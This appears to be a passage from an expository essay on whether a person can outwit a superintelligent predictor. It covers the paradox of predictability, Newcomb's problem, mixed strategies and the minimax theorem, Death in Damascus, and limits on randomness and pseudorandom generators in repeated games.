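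The theorem guarantees only that *some* questions have no shortcut. A particular predictor may be easy to predict without simulating it. If the guard always goes to the door the person used last time, the person can notice this without special computing power. Scriven remarks that a new insight can be as useful as new data in what he calls the prediction war. An enhanced human can far more realistically hope to find a regularity in the predictor's behavior than to simulate it.

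The physicist David Wolpert proved a different kind of limit, which holds however much computing power either side has. Imagine two devices, each with a dial for selecting a question and a lamp that shows green for yes and red for no. We set the first device to answer "Is the other lamp green?" and the second to answer "Is the other lamp red?" The first is right only if the lamps match, and the second only if they differ, so they can't both be right. This means that if we can set the two dials independently, the devices can't both be able to infer each other. The person and the predictor therefore can't both be infallible about each other. But the theorem allows the predictor to foresee everything the person does while the person foresees nothing the predictor does.

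### Sealed predictions

Later writers made the argument without a calculating person. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will turn on, it turns on the other. The box could be built on a tabletop, yet a predictor that has to feed it the forecast will fail, however much it knows and however fast it computes, because the box always acts after the forecast. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. It seems paradoxical because a being that knew the complete state of the world, and the laws that fixed everything in it, should be able to foresee which light comes on.

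The box suggests that the halting problem isn't essential here. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) argues this against the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who had traced every version of the paradox to questions that no program can settle. Rummens argues that everything is decidable in some versions. Anyone who knows what the box has received can say which light will come on.

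Ismael's own solution is that no being inside the world could know the world's complete state. To be sure of a future event, a predictor would need to know about everything that can influence that event. Some of those influences travel at up to the speed of light and haven't reached the predictor when it makes its forecast. This is an extreme case of the missing inputs that can spoil a simulation. It would rarely help the person, because radiation arriving from deep space hardly ever affects which door somebody takes. Dorst prefers an explanation based on the nature of physical laws. If laws are summaries of everything that ever happens, including what the box does later, a being inside the world may be unable to know them all in advance.

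Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think we can resolve the paradox without denying that a perfect predictor is possible. They compare it to saying, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you hear me, you won't." The sentence contradicts itself, but that doesn't show that what you eat is unpredictable. Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, similarly concludes that nobody can predict something while acting to make their own prediction false, and he considers this obvious.

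This deflationary reading seems right for the contest with a superintelligence. Rummens notes that a predictor facing a defier can work out the correct answer and store it in memory, but can't reveal it without making it wrong. Aaronson concludes that none of these arguments applies if the predictor seals its forecast until the person has acted. The two-door game works this way, since the person chooses without seeing the guard.

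But a sealed prediction is useless to the predictor until it acts on it, and the action may reveal the prediction. Scriven's example is an insurance agent who reads a driver's record and refuses to cover him. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully and proves the agent wrong. In the two-door game, the guard might give away the prediction by coughing behind the door. Scriven advises a predictor that has secret and effective data about someone to save it for when a great deal is at stake, because using the data once may reveal that the predictor has it.

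### What a predictor can gain by announcing

A predictor can announce one prediction and act on another. Suppose a person has vowed to do the opposite of whatever the predictor tells them. The predictor announces that they will take the left door, but privately forecasts that they will take the right one and guards it. The person defies the announcement and walks into the guard. Lewis and Richardson point out that a predictor can't avoid being defied by reversing its own forecast, because the defier will do the opposite of whatever it finally settles on. This holds if the defier can work out the final forecast. A defier who only hears announcements is easier to control than someone who ignores them.

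The predictor can also steer people without saying anything false. Ismael imagines asking an oracle which answer it is about to show on its screen. Whatever it shows is true, so it can choose the answer whose effects it prefers.

Predictions about people can be self-fulfilling. Suppose an anxious investor would sell if told "you will sell", taking it as a sign of trouble, but would be reassured by "you will hold" and hold. Either forecast would come true, so a predictor that wants to buy the shares cheaply will forecast a sale. It could do this for years with a perfect record, and everyone would credit its insight into people, even though some of its success came from influencing them. An investor who habitually defies forecasts avoids this trap but can be manipulated with false ones.

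Announced percentages are harder to defy than definite forecasts. The economist Herbert Simon, whose work Scriven discusses, showed that pollsters can sometimes publish a forecast that allows for its own effect. Suppose that when a poll gives a candidate *p* percent, some supporters stay at home and the candidate receives 70 − 0.2*p* percent. A forecast of 50 percent then leads to a result of 60, and a forecast of 60 leads to 58, but a forecast of 58.3 comes true. Scriven objects that the result may jump as the forecast changes. If a block of voters changes sides as soon as a poll shows the candidate with a majority, there may be no forecast that comes true.

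Scriven also claims that a single person can defy a forecast given as a percentage. If they are told that they will take an option *r* percent of the time, they can take it 100 − *r* percent of the time. But this rule fails when the forecast is 50 percent, because following it confirms the forecast. In the two-door game, going left half the time is also the best the person can do against a predictor that knows their probabilities. They could falsify the 50 percent forecast by going left every time they hear it, but a predictor that knew about this habit would put the guard on the left.

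### When the person can run the predictor

If the person has more computing power than the predictor, they can win the two-door game every time by running the predictor, seeing where it will put the guard and leaving by the other door. In Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the opaque box only if it expects the person to leave the transparent one behind, the same power can make the person much poorer. Gary Drescher devised a case that shows this, called "agent simulates predictor", which Vladimir Slepnev presented on the online forum LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem*.

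Drescher's predictor is too weak to simulate the person in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of how they reason. The person can simulate the predictor completely, so they find out what it has put in the opaque box before they choose. Whatever they find, taking both boxes gets them $1,000 more than taking one, so they take both. The predictor can't follow the person's huge computation, but it understands that somebody who learns the contents first will take both boxes in either case, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The person's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and they take both boxes and get $1,000.

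Someone with less computing power, whom the predictor correctly expected to take one box, would have received $1,000,000. The extra power cost the more powerful person $999,000, although neither they nor the predictor made a false prediction.

Once the simulation has finished and the person sees that the box is empty, taking only that box would leave them with nothing, even if they realize why it is empty. Anything that helps has to happen before they look. Suppose they first choose a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and that the predictor can tell which policy they have chosen.

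| Policy on learning the prediction | Predictions that would come true | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, whatever the prediction | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes, whatever the prediction | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor foresaw | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000, as the predictor prefers |
| Do the opposite | Neither | $1,001,000 if it foresaw one box, $0 if it foresaw both |

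Only the policy of always taking one box guarantees the million. Strangely, it requires the person to take the opaque box alone even if it is empty, but an accurate predictor never puts them in that position, because it fills the box for anyone willing to do this. A person whose policy is to do whatever the predictor foresaw can be steered by it. A person who defies the prediction could get slightly more than a million, but will get nothing if the predictor leaves the box empty whenever no forecast can be right.

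LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists Abram Demski's later proposal of policy selection, in which an agent thinks briefly, settles on a policy for using whatever it learns afterwards, and sticks to it. The difficulty is knowing when to settle, because an agent that does so very early may choose badly out of ignorance, while one that waits too long will already have worked out what is in the box. A cruder solution is for the person to give up the ability to simulate the predictor, or to let someone else choose for them under binding instructions.

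The predictor pays anyone it can trust to take one box, so a very fast thinker with the right policy gets the same million as a slow one. The problem therefore doesn't quite punish people for being clever, though some feel it is unfair for that reason. A fast thinker may still find it harder to earn the predictor's trust, because a weak predictor can't examine all of a much stronger mind's reasoning and has to consider that the person may be planning to reconsider at the last moment. To benefit from a good policy, an enhanced human would need to make part of their own mind simple enough for the predictor to check.

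### Who moves last

Running the predictor makes the person the follower in a Stackelberg game, in which the predictor moves first and the person responds. This gives the person the advantage in the two-door game. If they know where the guard is, they can always escape by taking the other door, which requires almost no intelligence. If the guard's position stays hidden, they have no prediction to defy, and their chances depend on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor announces a forecast before placing the guard, it can exploit a habit of defiance by guarding the door it didn't forecast.

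In Newcomb's problem, the person chooses after the predictor, and being free to respond to the prediction puts them at a disadvantage. The predictor fills one box only if it expects the person to leave the other box behind, even when they know the first is full. A person who can see the prediction therefore does better by committing in advance to take only the first box, as long as the predictor knows about the commitment.

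## Guessing games and the use of chance

A person who can't see the guard can't deliberately go against the prediction, but they can still choose a door by flipping a coin. If the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land, simulating the person doesn't help it place the guard. How much the coin helps the person depends on the odds they give each door, and the best odds are not always even.

### Odds that are safe to announce

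Suppose the left door is worth 3 to the person because a car is waiting outside, and the right door is worth 1 because it leads to a long walk. The person gets 0 if the guard catches them, and the predictor wants them to get as little as possible. Let *p* be the probability that the person takes the left door. If the guard is at the left door, the person averages 1 − *p*. If the guard is at the right door, they average 3*p*.

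A predictor that knows *p* will choose the position that gives the person the lower average, so the person wants that lower average to be as high as possible. This happens when the two averages are equal, at 1 − *p* = 3*p*, or *p* = 1/4. The person then averages 3/4 wherever the guard stands.

The person does best by taking the better door only one time in four, because the predictor loses more by leaving that door unguarded and so guards it more often. If the person chose by flipping a fair coin, the predictor would always guard the better door, and the person would average only 1/2.

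The predictor also has a best plan. If it guards the richer door with probability *g*, the person averages 3(1 − *g*) by choosing that door and *g* by choosing the poorer one. The two averages are equal at *g* = 3/4, where each is again 3/4. When both sides play their best plans, the person escapes five times in eight, nearly always through the poorer door.

The two answers agree because of the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. In any zero-sum game between two players with finitely many actions, there is a number *v*, the value of the game. One player has a mixed strategy that secures an average of at least *v* against anything the other does, and the other has one that concedes no more than *v*. If *x* and *y* are the two players' mixed strategies and *u* is the first player's average payoff, then

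max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*.

The left side is what the person gets if they announce their odds and the predictor replies. The right side is what they get if the predictor announces first. The two are equal, so the person loses nothing by announcing the right odds or having a scan reveal them. Without chance, the order matters, because a person who must name a door first gets 0, while one who sees the guard first gets at least 1.

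Enhancement can help here because a better mind may find the right odds where an ordinary one would just flip a fair coin. In this game, using the right odds raises the average from 1/2 to 3/4. Once the person uses them, the predictor can't exploit the person any further, despite its greater intelligence. Calculating the odds is easy with two doors but can be very hard in a game with many moves.

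### Knowing the odds and knowing the draw

All this assumes that the predictor learns only the odds. If it can also predict how the coin will land, it guards the correct door every time.

| Person's plan | Average if the predictor knows only the odds | Average if it foresees the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the richer door | 0 | 0 |
| Toss an even coin | 1/2 | 0 |
| Take the richer door one time in four | 3/4 | 0 |

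If the predictor foresees the draw with probability *f* and otherwise knows only the odds, the person's best plan is still to take the richer door one time in four, which yields an average of (1 − *f*) × 3/4. A hidden camera that records half the tosses would cut that average from 3/4 to 3/8.

The middle column describes mixed-strategy simulation and the last one pure-strategy simulation. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) treat each as something a player can buy. Against a person who uses the right odds in the unequal game, learning the odds is worth nothing to the predictor, while foreseeing the draw is worth 3/4. Similarly, the paper proves that in any game, every Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium when a player can pay for mixed-strategy simulation, because the buyer would be paying to learn odds they were already responding to.

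The timing of the draw also matters. In the paper's rock-paper-scissors example, a robot that draws its move at random during the game is safe from mixed-strategy simulation. But if the robot's owner instead chooses at random among three robots, one that can only play rock, one paper and one scissors, either kind of simulation reveals the move, because the draw is over before the simulation starts. Likewise, if someone tosses a coin at breakfast and remembers the result, a scan at noon reveals it. They need to toss the coin after the scan, somewhere the predictor can't see it before posting the guard.

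In a zero-sum game, the person always wants to hide the random draw. When both sides can gain by cooperating, hiding it can hurt them both. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it steals the money, Bob gains what Alice loses. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot. If the simulation lets her foresee the draw, both can gain, as with the saver and the AI assistant.

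If Alice can learn only the odds, that benefit disappears. Bob can swap a fully honest robot for one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, and she will still lend. He can keep lowering the figure to five-sixths, where she gains nothing on average by lending. But then she can't recover the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulation she doesn't lend. The paper proves that mixed-strategy simulation fails this way whenever the simulated player sees the other's move before acting.

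Mixed-strategy simulation can work if Alice has a cautious option, such as a deal in which she and Bob each gain $10,000 if the robot is honest and she loses only $25,000 if it isn't. She will prefer this option if the chance that the robot is honest falls below about 88 percent. Bob earns more when she trusts him fully, so he has a reason to keep the chance above that level, where she can afford the fee. The paper finds that this kind of simulation can also help players who have to coordinate as well as trust each other.

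Mixed-strategy simulation helps in some games where pure-strategy simulation doesn't. Suppose Bob must keep his share of the profits behind a password. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice could foresee his random draws, work out the password and take the money, so he won't deal with her. With mixed-strategy simulation, she would learn only the odds, so a random password is safe. The paper also proves that deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation would help in a given game is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast for all large games.

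### Choosing without a device

A person with no coin can try to be random in their head, but choosing each option in the right proportion isn't enough. Suppose someone leaves a building every evening by one of two equally good doors and tries to mix them up, but switches doors 60 percent of the time. In the long run they use each door equally often, yet a predictor that always guards the door they didn't use the night before will catch them on 60 percent of evenings. To be safe, they must make each choice independently of everything the predictor knows, including their earlier choices.

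It is hard to meet that condition by effort alone, because the copy has the same reasons as the person for thinking "left would be too obvious now." Centaur, the model trained on psychological experiments, typically gave people's actual next choice a probability of 64 percent. Most of those people had no reason to be unpredictable, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they could do if they tried. But if a predictor could foresee someone's choice between two equal doors that well, the person's chance of escape would fall from 50 percent to 36 percent.

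An outside device avoids the problem, provided the predictor can't foresee its output. *Cheating Omega*, an online essay about using chance in Newcomb's problem, warns that a simple computer algorithm won't work against a sufficiently advanced predictor, which can reproduce the sequence. A good enough algorithm with a short secret input can still defeat a predictor with limited computing power. A tossed coin is better than a simple algorithm, but it follows ordinary mechanics, and a machine observing the toss might calculate how the coin will land. Quantum measurements are the safest choice, because standard physics gives only the odds of their results. Whether the brain contains a quantum source of randomness is an open question, but a person carrying a quantum device doesn't need one.

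A physicist commenting on *The Unexpected Clanging*, a puzzle about a predictor that targets beliefs, suggests that the person stand a few tens of feet from the predictor and make a random choice by taking a quantum reading a few tens of nanoseconds before the deadline. Light travels about a foot in a nanosecond, so no signal could reach the predictor in time, however intelligent it was. The physicist concedes that the predictor could still sabotage the device or the person.

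### Death in Damascus, with and without a coin

The traveller who meets Death faces the same problem as a player in the two-door game, with their life at stake. Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the story into decision theory in 1978. When the traveller leans towards either Damascus or Aleppo, the other city looks safer. According to Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, this can send some decision theories into an endless loop.

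*Functional Decision Theory* describes a version in which the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000. Since Death predicts perfectly, fleeing can't save the traveller, and a traveller with no coin to flip does best to stay at home and keep the money. The paper also considers a traveller who chooses where to go by using a pseudorandom source that Death can predict but they can't. They would no longer have a reason to change their mind, because they wouldn't know where they were going. But being unable to predict their own choice wouldn't protect them, because Death could still predict it and meet them there.

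In 2014, the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a real coin to the case. For a small fee, a merchant offers to toss it to decide which city the traveller goes to. Death can foresee whether the traveller will accept, but not how the coin will land. Lu retells the case in *On Dicing with Death*, with survival worth 10 and death 0. If the fee is *d*, the toss is worth 5 − *d* on average, while choosing a city outright is worth almost nothing because Death is nearly always right.

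Buying the toss seems obviously sensible, yet causal decision theory appears to forbid it. Let *x* be the traveller's confidence that Death is in Aleppo. Under causal decision theory, staying in Damascus is worth 10*x*, going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − *x*), and the toss is worth 5 − *d*. Whatever *x* is, one of the first two is worth at least 5, so the toss is never best. Ahmed presents this as a counterexample to the theory. Evidential decision theory, which judges each act by what would probably be true if the person did it, recommends the toss. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) groups the original story with Newcomb's problem as cases where the evidential theory picks the more rewarding act and the causal one doesn't.

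The blog post *Dicing with death* objects that the calculation holds *x* fixed while the traveller makes up their mind. A traveller who starts to favor Damascus should become more confident that Death is there, which makes Aleppo look better. Their deliberation can settle only at perfect indecision, and then something in their mind has to break the tie. To the traveller, this works like a coin flip, but whether it is as good as one depends on what Death can foresee. The post distinguishes four possibilities.

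| What Death can foresee | Average if the mind breaks the tie | Average if the traveller pays for the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the mind nor the coin | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Only the coin | 5 | −*d* |
| Only the mind | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | −*d* |

The third row is the relevant one for someone facing a detailed simulation, and it is where the post finds that causal decision theory has trouble. Indecision means certain death in this case, so any definite choice looks better, but each city looks wrong as soon as the traveller settles on it. Deciding to buy the coin toss is unstable too, because a traveller who is sure they will buy it can expect the same even chance by going straight to Aleppo for free. The post suggests that the theory may permit no option here, but accepts that deciding to toss is the best of the bad states to be in.

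To defend the causal view, the post supposes that the traveller will lose their arms if they toss the coin. Someone confident of tossing might then reason that Death chose a city without knowing how the coin would land, so they could walk to Aleppo with the same even chance of survival and keep their arms. But Death would have foreseen that a traveller who reasons this way would walk to Aleppo, so only a traveller who wouldn't act on this reasoning has an even chance there.

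Lu objects that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can predict people so well and coins so badly, and argues that the case for the toss weakens once we look for an explanation. If Death simulates the traveller, the explanation is simple, because Death has a copy of the traveller's mind but not of the coin. Then buying the toss seems arithmetically right to me, if survival is all the traveller cares about and the fee is less than 5.

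### A predictor that acts on beliefs

In *The Unexpected Clanging*, Omega responds to what a person expects, whereas Death responds to what the traveller does. One of two boxes holds a toy-sized monkey that will clang a cymbal in an hour. The person estimates the probability *p* that the monkey is in the first box. Omega has already simulated their whole deliberation and put the monkey in the first box with probability *q* = *p*/2. If *p* is 0, or the person forms no estimate, Omega set *q* = 1.

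No estimate can be right, because Omega makes the true figure half of any estimate above 0. An estimate of 60 percent makes the true figure 30 percent, and an estimate of 30 percent makes it 15. An estimate of 0 is also wrong, because Omega then puts the monkey in the first box for certain. The essay concludes that the person can't win and has to accept that a powerful enough agent can do this to them.

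The puzzle depends on the jump at 0. One reader suggests that if Omega's rule were continuous, so that small changes in *p* made only small changes in *q*, some estimate would have to be correct. Under the rule *q* = 1 − *p*, for example, an estimate of one half would be correct. Pollsters face the same problem when publishing a forecast of a majority makes voters abruptly switch sides.

Another reader asks why being slightly wrong should matter. If the person estimates a 1 percent chance that the monkey is in the first box, Omega's rule makes the true chance half a percent, an error too small to care about. The rule makes their belief false without making them worse off, and they can even profit from it. If they can bet on where the monkey is, they should bet on the second box, and they will win 99.5 percent of the time.

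A coin is less useful here than in the Damascus case. The person can use it to choose which box to bet on, and if Omega can't foresee how it lands, a fair coin will pick the right box half the time. But they can't use it to decide what to believe. If they know that Omega follows this rule, they will still see that any estimate they settle on is wrong.

### Two coins against Omega

In Newcomb's problem, the million dollars is in the opaque box only if Omega expects the person to take that box alone. The author of *Cheating Omega* plans to make two quantum coin tosses after Omega has filled the boxes. If both land tails, the author will take both boxes, and otherwise only the opaque one. Omega can't foresee the tosses, so its best forecast is one box, which has a 75 percent chance. It therefore puts in the million. The average payoff is

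3/4 × $1,000,000 + 1/4 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,250.

This is $250 more than someone gets by always taking one box. More generally, a person who takes both boxes with probability *r* gains an extra $1,000 × *r*, as long as *r* stays below one half so that one box remains the more likely choice. The gain can get arbitrarily close to $500 but never reach it. At exactly one half, Omega has no reason to favor either forecast, and above one half it leaves the box empty.

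The scheme works even if Omega is imperfect. If Omega reverses its forecast at random 1 percent of the time, always taking only the first box averages $990,000 and the two-coin plan averages $990,250. The extra $250 comes from sometimes taking the second box too, which adds $1,000 whatever is in the first.

If Omega *could* foresee the tosses, it would leave the opaque box empty whenever both coins were going to land tails, and the plan's average payoff would fall to $750,250.

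Omega can also defeat the plan by foreseeing only the decision to use coins, which a detailed simulation would show. A reader of the essay points out that, in the first endnote of Nozick's original paper, the predictor doesn't put the million in the box if it foresees that someone will consciously randomize their choice. The two-coin plan then averages $250, because the person gets $1,000 the one time in four they take both boxes and nothing otherwise.

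The gamble is therefore a bad bet unless the person is almost certain that Omega has no such rule. If *s* is the probability that Omega has one, the gamble pays $1,000,250 − $1,000,000 × *s* on average, which is more than taking one box pays only if *s* is below 1 in 4,000.

Readers of the essay argued about whether Omega could apply the rule strictly. One said that nobody takes one box with a probability of exactly 1, if only because they might die before choosing. The reply was that Omega could ask for a probability above 99.95 percent. Someone could still randomize within that margin but would gain at most 50 cents. Another reader proposed that Omega remove a share of the million equal to the probability of taking both boxes. Every percentage point of *r* would then cost the person $9,990 on average. The author objected that this is a different game, since Omega may only fill the box or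 leave it empty.

Chance may be more useful in Newcomb's problem when the simulation is unreliable. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) considers a predictor that runs several imperfect simulations of a person to improve its forecast, and shows that the person may then do best to choose at random. This argument works only if the person cannot tell whether they are one of the simulations.

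### More doors

Choosing at random lets the person win some of the time, but it can't make any particular win certain. With *n* equally good doors and one guard, the person does best by picking each door with probability 1/*n*, and escapes with probability 1 − 1/*n*. No other odds do better against a predictor that knows them, because some door must have a probability of at least 1/*n*, and the predictor can put the guard there.

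Flipping a coin works well for someone who plays many small games and cares about the total, but badly for someone who must win every game. A person who has to choose the right door in ten two-door buildings in a row has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and a better coin or a cleverer way of using it won't improve those odds.

Adding doors improves the chance of escape. With ten doors in each building instead of two, the chance of getting through all ten buildings rises to about 35 percent. An enhanced human therefore benefits from noticing an overlooked window, even though their simulated copy will notice it too, because the predictor learns of another exit but still has only one guard.

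## Secrets, computing power and repeated play

A person who plays the two-door game once needs one coin toss that the predictor can't foresee. Someone who plays it every day for years needs thousands, and the predictor may be able to prevent further tosses by taking away their coins and devices. If the person tossed a coin many times in private after the scan, memorized the results and can't toss any more, their protection depends on how many results they memorized and how much computing power the predictor has.

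### What a secret bit is worth

One fair coin toss gives one *bit* of randomness, so a person who has memorized *r* tosses holds one of 2^*r* equally likely secrets. Suppose the predictor has unlimited computing power and knows everything else about the person, including the rule they use to turn the secret into choices of door. Before each round, it can simulate the person once with each possible secret, rule out the secrets that don't fit the doors they have taken so far, and guard the door that most of the remaining secrets lead to.

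Reusing old tosses doesn't work against this predictor. Suppose the person has memorized two tosses. They use one to choose a door on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and on Wednesday they go left if the two tosses matched and right if they differed. The predictor saw which doors the person took on Monday and Tuesday, so it knows both tosses and which door to guard on Wednesday, even though Wednesday's choice taken alone is equally likely to be left or right. On average, the person escapes once in the three days and never after that.

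In general, *r* secret bits allow at most *r*/2 escapes on average, however many rounds the game lasts. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) proved an equivalent result for a game in which two players each show one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. This is the two-door game with coins instead of doors. If the predictor scores 1 for a catch and −1 for an escape, it can average at least 1 − *r*/*n* per round over *n* rounds. That average is the number of catches minus escapes, divided by *n*, so the expected number of escapes is at most *r*/2.

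The proof compares what the person gains in a round with what they give away. Let *q* be the share of the remaining secrets that lead to the left door. The predictor guards the likelier door, so the person escapes with a probability equal to the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. Their choice also tells the predictor something about the secret. The average amount, in bits, is the entropy of *q*:

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

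Entropy is 0 when the choice is certain and 1 when *q* is one half. The escape probability, which is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, is never more than half of *H*(*q*). *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) uses this fact to limit how often a good guesser is wrong. The escape probability equals half the entropy at *q* = 0 and *q* = 1/2. Between those points the entropy curve bulges upwards while the escape probability follows a straight line, and from 1/2 to 1 both are mirrored. Each expected escape therefore uses up at least two bits of the secret. Since the secret holds only *r* bits, the expected number of escapes is at most *r*/2.

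The person gets the most escapes per bit by making left and right equally likely. If 90 percent of the remaining secrets lead left, the person escapes 10 percent of the time and gives away 0.47 bits, which is nearly five bits per escape. The best plan is to use one whole bit in each of *r* rounds and accept capture in the others. The players in Budinich and Fortnow's example use their bits in the opening rounds, but if some rounds matter more than others, the person should keep their bits for those. The person gains nothing by reacting to the guard's earlier moves. *On finite strategy sets for finitely repeated zero-sum games* (2003) shows that a player who can mix only a limited number of plans against an unrestricted opponent can play optimally with plans that ignore the opponent's moves.

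The same limit applies to biased coins. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, prove the limit for any source of randomness, measured by its entropy, so a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time counts for 0.47 bits per toss. They also report Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada's result for zero-sum games with other payoffs. In the game where one door was worth 3 and the other 1, playing the right odds of one in four uses 0.81 bits per round and earns 3/4 on average, and each bit is worth at most about 0.92.

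A fixed secret can be enough even for an endless game if later rounds matter less. Suppose each round counts for 1 percent less than the one before, so that winning every round would be worth 100 in total. By Budinich and Fortnow's formula, a person with 917 secret bits can play the first 917 rounds at random, and the predictor's winnings after that total less than 0.01.

### A thousand rounds with 128 bits

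Suppose the game lasts 1,000 equally important rounds and the person has a 128-bit secret. If they use the bits directly, they have an even chance of escaping in 128 rounds and no chance in the other 872, so they can expect to escape 64 times.

The person can also use the secret to drive a *pseudorandom generator*, a procedure that computes a long sequence from a short secret. The 1,000 choices it computes from the 128 bits look like separate coin tosses to anyone with limited computing power. A predictor with unlimited computing power can still test all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possible secrets. Each round rules out about half of those that remain, so after about 128 rounds only one or a few are left. A predictor that can neither search the whole list nor find a shortcut learns almost nothing from the person's moves and guesses right only about half the time.

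| What the predictor has | Expected escapes in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| The generator and the secret | 0 |
| The generator and unlimited computing power | At most 64 |
| The generator, but no way to break it | About 500 |

The predictor has the generator in every row. A scan that reveals how the person computes their choices does little harm by itself, as long as the person created the secret after the scan.

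A predictor that tested 10^18 secrets per second would need about 11 trillion years to try every possible secret. At 10^30 per second, it would need only 11 years. But if the person had spent a few more minutes tossing the coin another 128 times, the predictor's work would be multiplied by 2^128 and the search would take more than 10^39 years. These figures assume that the predictor has to try the secrets one by one, and a superintelligence might find a better method.

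### Whether it could break the generator

Secure generators exist if and only if *one-way functions* do. A computer can evaluate a one-way function quickly, but no fast method, given an output, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. A printed phone directory is a rough illustration, since it's much quicker to find a number from a name than a name from a number.

Budinich and Fortnow study the repeated game, assuming that each player's computing time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds *n*, such as *n*³. If one-way functions exist, both sides can play almost perfectly in long enough games with very little randomness. With √*n* coin flips, for example, a million rounds would need only 1,000 flips. If one-way functions don't exist, almost perfect play with so little randomness is impossible.

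One half of the proof turns a successful predictor into a test for randomness. The predictor catches the person half the time when the choices come from real coin tosses. If it did noticeably better against the generator, its score would be a fast test that distinguishes the generator's output from coin tosses, and by definition no such test exists for a secure generator. The other half uses Andrew Yao's theorem that if a fast test can distinguish a sequence from coin tosses, a fast method can guess the sequence's next entry with better than even odds. Without one-way functions, every generator is predictable in this way, and an opponent can exploit that.

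Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, a question Hubáček and colleagues call the major open problem of cryptography. They work out what an opponent could do if there were none. The opponent would play the safe odds while a learning algorithm reconstructed the hidden secret from the moves, then forecast the next choice and act on the forecast. The number of moves needed would grow in proportion to the secret's length. This would work in any repeated two-player zero-sum game that requires mixing, whenever the amount of randomness grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

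However, their proof guarantees only a small gain, equivalent to a better-than-even chance in a single round of the whole game. Nobody knows how much more a fast opponent could gain. So even if one-way functions don't exist, nobody has shown that a predictor with realistic computing power could limit the person to 64 escapes in 1,000 rounds. The person would be unwise to rely on this gap in the proof, because a predictor that recovered the secret once could presumably keep using it.

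The positive theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because it only covers what happens as games and secrets grow without limit. It doesn't guarantee the security of a 128-bit secret or of the particular generator the person has chosen. Even if one-way functions exist, that generator could have a flaw no human has noticed. The objection that a superintelligence might break the cipher is therefore a good one, and mathematicians can't currently answer it.

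Budinich and Fortnow also describe a generator that needs a shorter secret, with only a few bits for each doubling in the length of the game. An opponent could try every possible secret in a time that grows as a power of *n*, so the generator is safe only against someone who can't compute for that long. The player using it has to compute for longer than the opponent, much as a person who wants to defy a prediction needs more steps than the predictor. A superintelligence could therefore use such a generator against a human, but not the reverse.

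People whose interests are not wholly opposed need far less randomness. In one of Hubáček and colleagues' examples, two players each earn 3 per round by cooperating, and either can earn 6 once by cheating. The other player then punishes the cheater, who can get at most −3 per round from then on. In the last round, when no punishment can follow, both toss a coin and average 0. Cheating in the second-to-last round gains 3 and then loses 3 in the last, and cheating earlier is worse, so neither player has a reason to cheat. One coin toss each is enough for a game of any length.

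### When the predictor's memory is limited

Game theorists have also compared opponents by memory instead of speed. They model each player as a *finite automaton*, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its state determines its move, and the opponent's move determines its next state. Someone who keeps to the same door after an escape and switches after a capture is an automaton with two states. The predictor can beat them by switching the guard every round, because they will then choose the guarded door from the second round on, whatever happens in the first.

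With more states, the person can follow a less obvious rule. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) studies endless zero-sum games in which each player picks an automaton, possibly at random, with a limited number of states, and the payoff is the long-run average. If the person has *k* states and the predictor has *k*^10, or any other fixed power of *k*, the predictor's advantage shrinks to nothing as *k* grows. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that in the two-door game the predictor becomes effectively clairvoyant when it has about 2^*k* states. The approach to that point is gradual, since with 1.999^*k* states the predictor already wins nearly every round.

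The larger automaton wins by testing hypotheses. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) describes Ben-Porath's method, in which the predictor treats the person as the first automaton on a list and plays perfectly against it. When the person escapes, the predictor crosses that automaton off and moves to the next. With ten states there are about 10^24 possibilities. Makarov noticed that the list needs to cover only how the person behaves after each capture, because there will be no more escapes if the hypothesis is right. That cuts the list for ten states to about 20,000. He proved that a single automaton with roughly 2^*k* states, times some power of *k*, can catch any *k*-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds, and that about 2^*k* states are necessary. The number of missed rounds, though finite, may be very large, so the result doesn't tell us much about a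 game of 1,000 rounds.

By these results, a predictor would need about 2^1000 states against a person with 1,000 states. But a machine with *b* bits of memory has 2^*b* states, so the predictor needs only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. Suppose the person goes through a secret list of 1,000 doors and then starts again from the top. A predictor that records the first pass will catch them every time from the second pass on. The exponential gap protects the person only if the predictor can't remember a list as long as theirs, and a superintelligence probably can.

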